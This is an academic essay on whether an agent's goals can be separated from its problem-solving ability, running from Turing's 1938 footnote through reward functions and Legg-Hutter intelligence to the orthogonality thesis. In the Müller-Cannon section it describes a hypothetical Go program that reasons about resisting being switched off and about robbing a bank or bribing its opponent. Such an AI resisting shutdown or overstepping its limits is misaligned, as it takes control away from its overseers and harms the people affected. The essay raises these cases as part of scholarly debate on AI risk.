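# Whether the Significance of a Problem Can Be Separated from the Ability to Solve It

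## Turing's machine and the choice of topic it leaves out

The computational theory of mind is the view that thinking is a form of computation, in which a mind takes in information, transforms it step by step according to rules, and produces an answer or an action. People who work on this view usually start from a stated problem, such as finding the shortest route, proving a theorem or winning a game, and explain how a system solves it. They say much less about where the problem came from or why anyone would want a solution. Some philosophers and scientists consider this a sensible division of labour. Others think it divides cognition in the wrong place, because choosing a problem, framing it and caring about it are part of what an able mind does.

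The *significance* of a problem is how much a solution matters to somebody, such as a patient or a community of number theorists. *Capability* is how well a system reaches answers or outcomes once the problem is in place. The claim that the two are separable can mean several things, which chess can illustrate. *Separation in the model* means that a theory describes capability and leaves out where problems come from, as a theory of chess can describe strong play without explaining why anyone plays. *Separation in the agent* is the much bolder claim that a system could have full capability even if nothing mattered to it, like a chess player who reached full strength while indifferent to winning and everything else. *Separation in performance* means that skill at judging which problems matter varies independently of skill at solving them. In chess, one could only find this out by testing whether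 strong players are also good at judging which openings deserve a year of study. These claims are easy to confuse, but an argument for one is not by itself an argument for the others.

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) is the natural starting point because he founded the theory of computation and stated in a footnote that he was leaving out the choice of topic. The relevant texts are in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a selection of his writings edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland.

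### Machines for families of questions

A *Turing machine*, which Turing introduced in 1936, is an abstract device with an endless tape, a scanner that sees one square of the tape at a time, and a finite number of internal states. What it does next depends on two things only, its state and the symbol on the scanned square. A finite table lists, for each such pair, what the machine prints or erases, whether it shifts one square to the left or right, and which state it enters. Turing's first example starts on a blank tape and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever, leaving a gap after each digit. In Copeland's simplified notation its whole table is this:

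| State | Scanned square | Operation | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | move right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, move right | d |
| d | blank | move right | a |

Turing does not explain where the table comes from, and for his purposes he had no need to. He did consider "choice machines", whose tables leave some steps open. Such a machine stops at each open step until "an external operator" has made an arbitrary choice, and he thought machines used to deal with axiomatic systems would work this way. He then dealt only with automatic machines, whose tables settle every move.

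Turing's central discovery was that one machine can do the work of all the others. Any machine's table can be written as a string of letters, and the string can be turned into a whole number. A *universal machine* that starts with another machine's string on its tape prints the same sequence as that machine. Turing wrote in 1948 that the "office work" of programming a universal machine replaces the work of building a new device for every job. Somebody still has to decide which string to write.

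The same paper shows that there are things no machine can do. A machine is *circle-free* if it goes on printing binary digits without end. Suppose a machine D could inspect the number of any machine and report correctly whether that machine is circle-free. Then D could be combined with the universal machine to make a new machine, H, which goes through the whole numbers in order and runs D on each. When H finds the r-th number that belongs to a circle-free machine, it imitates that machine until it has the machine's r-th digit, then prints this digit as its own r-th digit. If D works, H never gets stuck, so H is circle-free. But when H reaches its own number, it must find the r-th digit of its own output, and its only way to do so is to work out its own first r digits and copy the last. It therefore gets stuck without ever printing that digit, which contradicts its being circle-free, so D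 cannot exist.

The contradiction depends on D having to give a verdict on every machine, including H. A single yes-or-no question does not raise this obstacle. Suppose one machine prints "yes" and stops, and another prints "no" and stops. One of them correctly answers "Is the quadrillionth binary digit of pi a 1?", so a machine that answers the question exists, even if nobody knows which one it is. The same is true of "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?", if we grant that the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is either true or false. Proving or disproving the hypothesis would identify the correct machine, but it would not affect whether the question is computable, because that machine already exists.

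For this reason a *problem*, in computability theory, is a question with a fixed form and infinitely many instances, all of which a single procedure must answer. "Is the n-th binary digit of pi a 1?" is a solvable problem, because pi is among the numbers that Turing lists as computable. "Is machine number n circle-free?" is an unsolvable one. Turing stated explicitly that his results concern a "general process" for determining whether a given integer n has some property. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, draws attention to a remark in Turing's paper that shows why the word "general" matters. No machine computes the sequence whose n-th figure is 1 if machine n is circle-free and 0 if it is not. Yet Turing wrote that people might be able to calculate as many of its figures as anyone assigned, "but not by a uniform process", since they would need an essentially new method every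 so often.

Significance mostly belongs to single questions. Number theorists have cared about the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half, while hardly anyone cares about one remote digit of pi. In Turing's formalism, however, each of these questions is solved by a machine that prints one fixed answer. Grouping questions into families does not distinguish the significant ones either, because each question belongs to many families, some solvable and some not, and the choice of family has nothing to do with how much the question matters to anyone.

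Turing set out to say what a rule-following calculation is, which did not require ranking questions by importance. Leaving importance out is therefore not a defect in his theory, but it limits what one can infer from it. The theory treats important and trivial questions alike because it has no term for the difference, so this equal treatment cannot be evidence that the difference plays no part in the ability of people or systems to find proofs.

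### Intuition, ingenuity and a footnote

Turing came closer to the working mathematician in his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, which he finished in 1938 and published the next year. The thesis starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed how to construct, for any standard formal system of arithmetic, a true statement that the system cannot prove. One can add that statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system has an unprovable truth of its own, and so on. Turing studied progressions of such systems, indexed by the ordinal numbers, which continue counting beyond all the finite numbers. He called these progressions *ordinal logics* and wanted to know how much of this incompleteness they could overcome.

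In section 11 he explains the purpose of this work. Mathematical reasoning, he suggests, combines two faculties. *Intuition* makes spontaneous judgments that do not come from conscious trains of reasoning, as when somebody simply sees that a whole number breaks up into primes in only one way. *Ingenuity* helps intuition by arranging propositions, and perhaps figures and drawings, so that the remaining intuitive steps are hard to doubt. Ingenuity has a more definite role inside a formal logic, where the rules allow many steps at each stage of a proof and ingenuity picks out the profitable ones. Turing gave an example around 1940 in a letter to his former teacher Max Newman. He imagines searching for a formula with a certain property by working through all formulae one after another. A bystander writes one down and says "try that", and a short calculation confirms that it works. Turing says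 the bystander found the formula by ingenuity.

Ingenuity is unnecessary in principle. The rules of a formal logic give a mechanical method for listing everything the logic can prove, so finding a proof can be treated as a search through the list, and "in this way ingenuity is replaced by patience". Intuition is harder to eliminate, because Gödel's results imply that no finite set of rules can replace all of it. An ordinal logic can, however, confine intuition to judging whether a certain formula represents an ordinal. Turing proved that one of his logics covers every true statement of a large and interesting class, but then told Newman that the theorem was "completely useless" for producing proofs. One could use it to prove Fermat's last theorem, if that theorem is true, but only by assuming its truth when judging the formula.

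In the footnote to the words "intuition and ingenuity", Turing says that he is leaving out "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others" and is treating the mathematician's function as "simply to determine the truth or falsity of propositions".

Turing therefore leaves a further faculty unnamed, and its absence shows most when patient search replaces ingenuity. The search goes through a list of theorems to find "the theorem for which a proof is desired", but the model doesn't cover who desires the proof or why they want that theorem rather than the next one. Without that desire, the procedure only lists theorems. Early researchers in automated reasoning used this kind of listing as a baseline, called the "British Museum algorithm", and according to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) it yields "almost nothing anyone would call mathematics". The same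 paper holds that interest depends partly on who develops or uses the mathematics, most plainly in the divide between pure and applied mathematicians, which is a good reason to keep asking to whom a theorem matters. It treats how much of that interest is shared as an open question to measure.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, prove theorems about the gap between true statements and interesting ones. They define F as the set of statements that a perfect proof checker accepts, and H as the subset of those statements that are also valuable. A program that generates mathematics can use the checker to test any statement. It also receives a growing list of examples from H, but has no direct access to H itself. The list represents the published literature. The program's task is to produce new members of H, and each attempt is invalid, valid but trivial, or valuable.

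Their first result concerns programs that aim, eventually, to cover all the valuable statements they have not seen. For that aim, the checker makes nothing possible that was impossible without it. They explain that if two candidates for H lie inside the same F, the checker gives the same replies whichever is the true one, so consulting it cannot help anyone choose between them. The checker does provide soundness, since a program using it can cover everything valuable without ever asserting an invalid statement, but the program has to output a great deal of trivia on the way. Trivia is also easy to produce. One of their short scripts generated an impressive equation, verified by machine, that contains the golden ratio, the gamma function and the Riemann zeta function, but its whole content is that 1 + 1 = 2.

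Li and colleagues construct a family of hard cases in which the share of valuable statements a program can cover depends on how many trivial ones it may output. Let α be the share of valuable statements that the literature records. A program that outputs only finitely many trivial statements can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones. If it may output infinitely many, the limit rises to 1 − α/2, even if their share of the output shrinks towards zero. When α is 0.6, the two limits are 30 and 70 per cent.

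This is the nearest thing to a formal version of Turing's footnote, and it gives solid support to separation in the model, where one can specify validity completely without specifying value at all. Applying it beyond the model requires care. The theorems treat H as a fixed set, as if what is valuable were settled once and for everyone, which *What makes a theorem interesting?* doubts. And the hard cases are hard because the examples fit many candidates for H. In a more structured model of mathematics by the same authors, a single example is enough to identify the right candidate, and the program need not produce any trivia. A learner with good expectations about what valuable mathematics looks like can therefore make considerable progress, but it cannot get those expectations from a checker.

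Scholars have argued more about the intuition in Turing's thesis than about the faculty in its footnote. Copeland's introduction to the paper quotes the passage on the two faculties at length but omits the footnote. Hodges (2002), in *Alan Turing*, sees the thesis as a natural turn from the mind that follows a rule to the mind that does not. Hodges, Turing's biographer, had gone further in a 1997 book, where he claimed that Turing was open to the idea that intuition does something no Turing machine can do when he wrote the thesis, and dropped it around 1941, while breaking German naval codes. Copeland finds no textual evidence for this change, and cites Peter Hilton, Turing's wartime colleague and friend, who noticed none. Copeland reads Turing as holding that a mind passes through stages, each equivalent to some Turing machine, and that intuition supplies the new methods that lead from one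 stage to the next. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) adds that programs that learn to find proofs suggest that part of intuition can be learned, but whether all of it can remains to be tested.

Copeland seems to have the better argument about dates, since Hodges himself calls the turning point a guess. If either of them is right, or if machines do learn the whole of intuition, we would know more about how a mathematician or a program comes to judge that a proposition is true. But choosing which proposition to judge is a different matter, so Turing's footnote would need no change.

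Turing's lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 may bear more directly on the choice of topic. He predicted that machines would do more and more mathematics themselves, but said that a machine would need contact with human beings so that it could "adapt itself to their standards". *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) connects these standards with judgments of value, and takes Turing to mean that a good machine mathematician needs much the same qualities as a good human one. This is plausible, although "standards" could also cover more basic things such as rigour and notation. If this reading is right, Turing thought by 1947 that a sense of what is worth doing comes from a community, and that a machine would have to learn it from that community.

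### Discipline and initiative

He said more about the community a year later, in "Intelligent Machinery", a report for the National Physical Laboratory. The report treats a newborn child's cortex as an "unorganised machine", a mass of simple units with largely random connections, which training can organise for one purpose or another and might even turn into a universal machine. Turing then imagines an adult trained to be a universal machine and nothing more. He would carry out any order given in a suitable language, however complicated, but he would have no common sense and "would obey the most ridiculous orders unflinchingly". After carrying out all his orders, he would sink into a coma or perhaps fall back on a standing order, such as eating. Turing remarks that creatures rather like this do exist (neurologists have since described patients who resemble them), but that most people behave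 quite differently much of the time.

The training would use rewards and punishments. Turing designed a "P-type machine", which is a Turing machine with no tape and with gaps in its table. When the machine reaches a gap, it makes a random choice and enters it tentatively. A teacher's "pain" signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Turing worked through a small example by hand, using a machine with five rows in its table. It soon fell into a loop, alternating between the outputs B and A until a pain signal broke the cycle.

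Turing managed to produce a universal machine with a larger machine and an external memory, but he called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing". This is understandable, because he had to plan the machine's behaviour before training it. He first let it run under continuous pain for some thousands of steps and reconstructed its table from what it did. Next he worked out how to fill the gaps to get the behaviour he wanted. Then he applied pain for wrong choices and pleasure for right ones until the table matched his plan.

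"Pleasure" and "pain" here are names for two input lines that only affect the entries in the machine's table. The definition doesn't require that the machine feel anything or that anything matter to it. The teacher decides which choices are wrong, and in this experiment the teacher knew the finished table before the lessons began. The machine acquires a capability, but any significance in its acquiring that capability rather than another lies with the teacher.

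Turing writes that turning a brain or a machine into a universal machine is "the extremest form of discipline", but that discipline alone does not produce intelligence. He defines *initiative* as whatever else intelligence requires. For him, the task is to discover what initiative is in human beings and to copy it in machines. One could add it to a disciplined machine by letting the machine make more and more of its own choices, until its behaviour followed from a few general principles and it had "grown up". Or one could start with an unorganised machine and try to instil discipline and initiative together.

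Turing treats initiative as a matter of search, not as the faculty left out in the footnote of 1938, although the word suggests the power to start something without an order. Problems that call for initiative, he says, are very typically of the form "Find a number n such that …". This form covers more than it seems to, because one can pair off computer programs with whole numbers, so that looking for a program that does a certain job is looking for a number with a certain property. Trying the numbers in order would be hopeless, because the right one would normally lie somewhere between 2 to the power of 1,000 and 2 to the power of 1,000,000. A better plan is to build a logical system into the machine and have it search through proofs instead. Turing calls these "intellectual searches", and proposes to assume for now that all problems reduce to this form. He adds that it will be "time to think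 again" when a clear exception turns up.

Choosing a problem can also be stated as a search: find a number n such that n is the code of a problem worth working on. But the search cannot begin until somebody has said what makes a problem worth working on, in terms that a machine can test, so the choice has only moved from the number to the property. Turing could answer that the property may be anything a competent judge would approve, and that a machine might learn to predict the judge. That may be so, but the judge's approval would then serve the function he assigned in 1938 to the omitted faculty, and the search would supply what he called ingenuity or patience.

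Turing names two other kinds of search. In the genetical or evolutionary search, nature looks for a combination of genes, and the criterion is survival value. In the *cultural search*, "the human community as a whole" looks for new techniques. According to Turing, an isolated man develops no intellectual power. He must spend some twenty years among other people absorbing their techniques, after which he may make a few discoveries of his own and pass them on. Oddly, Turing gives a criterion for the intellectual search (the property stated in the problem) and for the evolutionary search, but does not say what makes a technique worth passing on. If the 1948 report has a place for the faculty that picks out topics of interest, it is probably in the cultural search, spread over many people and several generations, though he does not describe it.

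Both sides in the later debate can find some support in these texts. The man in the coma can pass for an agent with unlimited capability and no concerns of his own, which is what separation in the agent requires. But Turing introduced the man to show what a disciplined machine *lacks*, and denied that discipline is enough for intelligence. Turing's "initiative" offers only weak support for the view that caring about problems is part of intelligence, because he analyses it as a search for something already specified. He deliberately separated significance from capability in his models more than once, but he never says whether a mind could do without the faculty he had called most important. The texts contain no evidence on whether people who choose problems well also solve them well.

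In a BBC radio discussion of 1952, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite pressed Turing on this point. He argued that people learn from experience in general because they attend to what interests them, and that their interests come, by and large, from their appetites, desires, drives and instincts. To learn this way, a machine would need "something corresponding to a set of appetites". A machine that people "spoon-fed with particular problems", like a domestic pet, would never learn as variously as a human being does. Newman, another participant, conceded that existing machines had "rather restricted appetites" and then asked how a machine might invent a new mathematical concept. Turing said at the outset that he would not like to have to give rules for rating how useful a concept is, but he suggested that a machine could put words together more or less at random and give the combinations "marks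 for various merits". It might start with something easy, such as grouping rain, hail, snow and sleet under "precipitation". Newman thought this would take far too long, and Turing agreed that it would be "shockingly slow".

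## The goal as a separate input to cognition

Braithwaite's "appetites" belong to an old division of the mind between reason and desire, best known from the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776). In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and works out causes and effects, but that neither activity moves anyone to act. Hume's merchant adds up his accounts with another man because he wants to know what sum will clear the debt. If he had no wish to clear it, he would not care about the total.

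Reasoning can still change what people want, though only indirectly. Someone who wants to eat a fruit stops wanting to when they learn that it tastes bad, but they still want a pleasant taste. Eating the fruit was a *subgoal*, which a person pursues because it serves another goal. A *final goal* is one that a person or system pursues for its own sake. Hume thought that reasoning could overturn subgoals but not final goals, which is roughly what he meant by calling reason "the slave of the passions".

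Hume separated reason from passion as sources of action, but he did not think that people inquire equally well into things they don't care about. Later in the same book, he asks why people enjoy mathematics and philosophy. He says the pleasure lies mostly in exercising the mind, but people can't keep their attention on the truth they are after unless it also seems to have some importance. He compares them to a hunter who enjoys shooting partridges, which are fit for the table, but gets no satisfaction from shooting crows.

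Cognitive scientists restated the division as a rule about levels of explanation. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in *Vision* (1982) that one should first establish what an information-processing system computes and why, and only then how it does so and in what hardware. His example is a cash register, which performs addition because addition fits the rules of shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, and the total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the till or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Marr's "why" therefore explains why addition suits the job of charging customers, but not why anyone runs a shop.

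In "The Knowledge Level" (1982), Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a level above the program, at which a system is an agent with a body, possible actions, knowledge and goals. The only law at this level is the *principle of rationality*, by which an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Suppose a man wants to get home and believes that the last train leaves at eleven. We can predict that he will be at the station by eleven without knowing anything about his neurons. We do need to know both his goal and his belief, because a man who knows the train times might want to stay out, and the wish to get home doesn't tell us when he will leave. This is also why inferring goals from behavior is harder than it looks. Newell's principle requires goals but takes them as given.

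### One planner, two goals

The standard mathematics of decision-making gives the goal a slot of its own. A *Markov decision process*, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a *reward function* and a discount factor. The reward function assigns a number to each step and so states what the agent is to achieve. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the *planner* is the part of the model that turns the reward function into a policy. It can do this by solving one equation for all the states together:

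V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

Here V(s), the value of state s, is the largest discounted reward that an agent starting in s can expect. For each action a, the planner adds the immediate reward R to the discounted value of the next state s′ and averages this sum over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities P. It then chooses the action with the highest average.

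Imagine a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with an agent in the middle. Each step takes the agent one cell to the left or right, and a step into the wall leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, every other step brings 0, and γ is 0.9. From cell 4 the agent can collect the reward at once, so cell 4 is worth 1. Cell 3 is one step further off and is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, cell 2 is worth 0.81, and cell 1 is worth 0.729. In the middle, the planner compares a step to the right, worth 0.9, with a step to the left, worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and chooses right. Now move the reward to the other end:

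| Paying end | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | run ends |
| Left | run ends | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The middle cell is worth 0.9 whichever end pays. The agent now walks left, and nobody has touched a line of the planning code.

Raising the reward from 1 to 1,000 makes every value a thousand times larger but does not change the route. The size of a reward affects behaviour only when rewards compete, for instance if both ends have a reward and one is larger. If every reward is set to 0, the planner still runs, but all actions tie and the programmer's tie-breaking rule determines what the agent does. The planner therefore does not need any particular goal, but without a goal its calculations favour no action, which is much the same position Turing's perfectly disciplined man was in after carrying out his last order.

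The corridor example cleanly separates the goal from the ability to reach it, partly because thinking takes no effort in the model. The planner does the same calculation for a trivial reward as for a vital one, so nothing in the example corresponds to Hume's observation that people need a sense of importance to keep their minds on a question. The planner is also given its rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field in which agents learn policies by trial and error, states that sequential decision making "relies on the user to define the reward function". Some agents generate part of their own reward, but somebody still has to write the rule for doing so.

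### What a reward function cannot express

A goal that is a separate input needs a format. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that a stream of single numbers, called a reward signal, is enough, because everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of that signal. Researchers call this the *reward hypothesis*. According to the overview just quoted, whether it is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

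Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, made the question precise by defining a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each definition, they proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the states used to describe the environment. They also found efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task can be expressed and, if so, construct the reward function.

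A simple case in the corridor is a pair of policies that both send the agent right from the middle and differ only in what they prescribe for cell 2. An agent that starts in the middle never reaches cell 2 under either policy, so both earn the same rewards, and no reward function can rank one above the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) discusses a counterexample of this type. One could dismiss it because the difference never affects what the agent does.

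In a second case, which is harder to dismiss, an agent visits two rooms, once each, and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its designer wants the two presses to match and doesn't mind which colour they are. If the reward depends only on the present room and the present press, and later rewards count in full, a policy's total is the sum of two numbers, one for each room. The totals for red-red and blue-blue then add up to the same amount as the totals for red-blue and blue-red, because the same four numbers go into both sums. The two matching policies therefore cannot both beat the two mismatched ones.

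One way round this is to enlarge the state so that it records the first press, and then reward a match directly. But somebody has to notice that the first press belongs in the state, which is part of framing the problem. Another way is to use more than one score. One score could go up by 1 for red in the first room and down by 1 for red in the second, while another does the opposite, and the designer could require that neither end below zero. Both matching policies meet this requirement and both mismatched ones fail it. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

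Bowling and colleagues approached the hypothesis by asking what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a single reward to suffice. They found five. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility theory. The person can compare any two prospects. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them. Nothing is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The fifth condition is new and concerns time. Putting the same step before two possible futures may change the difference in value between them only by shrinking it by a factor specific to that step. A reward function, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step, represents a person's preferences if and only if they meet all five conditions.

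People's preferences don't always meet the conditions for expressing a goal as a single number. A woman who must choose between nursing her father and finishing a symphony may be unable to rank the two, yet not be indifferent between them. A parent may refuse to accept even the slightest added risk to their child's life for any sum of money. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out incomparable and incommensurable goals. Some of the things that matter most to people seem to be of these kinds, so a single number is a poor general way to represent significance. However, this is a limit on the format, because a designer can give a planner several rewards or an incomplete ranking, and the goal will still be an input from outside.

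### A measure that averages over goals

A theory of intelligence in general cannot settle on one reward function, because a system may do well at one goal and badly at the next. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through dozens of definitions from psychology and artificial intelligence and distilled them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They considered whether an agent might be intelligent without any objective at all, and set the possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

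Υ(π) = Σ over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent: any rule that turns the history so far into (chances of) a next action |
| μ | an environment, which takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards |
| E | the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
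| K(μ) | the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen universal Turing machine, the "reference machine" |
| Υ(π) | the agent's universal intelligence |

Each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. No computer can calculate K exactly, so the formula is a definition rather than a usable test.

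The measure still includes goals, which Legg and Hutter say the environment defines implicitly by determining when rewards arrive. The corridor with the reward on the right and the corridor with the reward on the left are two members of E. An agent that tries one end and turns round if it finds nothing there collects the reward in both, so it scores higher than an agent that always walks right, which collects it in only one. The measure averages performance over a vast collection of goals, giving more weight to environments that are simpler to describe, regardless of how much anybody cares about them. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, below an elementary learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Chess is only one environment, and it gets little weight because describing it takes a fairly long program.

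They justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person predicts 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this justification of the formula.

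The reference machine causes more trouble. Legg and Hutter knew that changing it could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the effect can be large. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run and that achieves the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. A different machine can give 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives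 it almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

These machines are contrived, as they agree, and requiring a natural machine would exclude them, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for what counts as natural. One proposal is to require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then the standard machine has to be chosen. Because the rewards are part of the environments, choosing how to weight environments also means choosing how much each goal counts. A universal measure of capability therefore still needs a ranking of goals, even if that ranking is implicit in a technical parameter and reflects nobody's concerns.

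Leike and Hutter also mention AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that plans just as well as AIXI but tries to get as little reward as possible. Legg and Hutter's formula gives it the lowest score of all. This is odd if capability is something an agent could use for any purpose, because the two agents differ only in their goals. The formula measures capability together with a willingness to pursue the reward on offer.

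### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the separation from a modelling convention into a claim about which minds are possible. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have "more or less any final goal". A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

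The phrase "more or less" allows for several exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a very complex goal. A system can be said to have a goal only if the goal is properly connected to its decisions, and that connection may also require some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine a goal of their choice.

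The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending only a claim about possibility and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile machines are probable. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more carefully, as the claim that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

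Hume's view would support the thesis, because if beliefs alone never motivate, insight alone cannot give an agent a goal. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume, because even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an intelligent agent might never acquire them, or might have standing desires strong enough to override them.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is also narrower than the claim that an agent's ability to solve problems can be separated from whether anything matters to it. His paperclip maker has a final goal that directs everything it does, but paperclips may or may not *matter* to it in the way a debt matters to a merchant. One could accept the whole thesis and still believe that nothing can be highly intelligent unless something matters to it.

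Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, bases an objection to the thesis on AIXI's dependence on its reference machine. Bennett argues that this machine is in effect AIXI's body, because it interprets everything AIXI does. Since every body is biased towards some goals over others, Bennett concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent. This is a good argument against a single scale of intelligence on which one could place an agent before knowing its goals, a scale that Bostrom's picture of two axes does suggest. It is a weaker argument against the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If a suitable body exists for every goal, as Bennett's argument seems to allow, then a capable sand-counter is possible, provided someone builds it the right body.

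### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence as Bostrom defines it but deny it for any richer kind. They call Bostrom's kind *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to serve a given goal. *General* intelligence, which people have, includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. People who warn of a superintelligent machine imagine one that exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive domain, and such a machine should also be better at reflecting on goals and revising them.

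They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general who gives up a battle has dropped only a subgoal and still aims to win the war. Their better example is an adult playing chess against a young child, where the adult may realise that crushing the child is not the point and let the child win.

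Müller and Cannon then imagine a Go program with immense instrumental intelligence. Those who fear such a program suppose that it could think beyond the game and realize that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that it might rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think all this would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

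Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider the thought but would reject it. If a paperclip maker wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, its only criterion for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current one. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the paperclip maker adopts the new goal, and promise a vast number of them if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

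This reply works for any machine built like the corridor planner, which stores its goal separately and uses everything else to pursue it. It is weaker as an account of minds in general. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine could not recognise that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine which switched goals for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. By that standard, no example of a changed mind could count against the thesis. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He also calls it debatable whether humans have final goals at all. If they don't, the adult at the chessboard is neither serving a fixed final goal nor replacing one, and a thesis about how intelligence combines with final goals may not describe people very well.

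A goal can also point to something the agent has yet to discover. *Value convergence through rational inquiry* considers goals of this kind, such as "do whatever is worth doing". Agents with such a goal might come to agree on what to pursue as they learn more. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, because other agents might lack such a goal.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends separation by assigning the reflection that Müller and Cannon describe to its own faculty, wisdom. On this account, intelligence takes a goal as given and optimises within it, while wisdom judges whether the goal merits the effort. Turing draws a similar distinction in his footnote, between the faculty that chooses the topic and those that distinguish true from false. Müller and Cannon could accept the distinction and count wisdom as part of general intelligence, so the disagreement so far is largely about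 what "intelligence" means. It becomes substantive if an agent without wisdom turns out to be worse at using its intelligence, and separating the two in an architecture cannot show whether it is. *Architectural Wisdom* admits that wisdom is harder to measure than intelligence.

### Whether reason can discover what matters

Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, have a more direct objection. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* starts from the premise that there are truths about morality. It argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including moral ones, and that moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a very good reason not to do it. It concludes that very intelligent agents are likely to be moral.

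Häggström says this argument requires that moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that anyone who learns them feels compelled to act on them. The last condition is a form of *moral internalism*. Häggström grants that most of his own reasoning would fail if all three conditions held, but doubts that they do. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of philosophers working on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, while only 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent favoured its opposite. Dung notes that realists are probably less inclined than others to be internalists, which makes the required combination rarer than one would expect from the separate figures.

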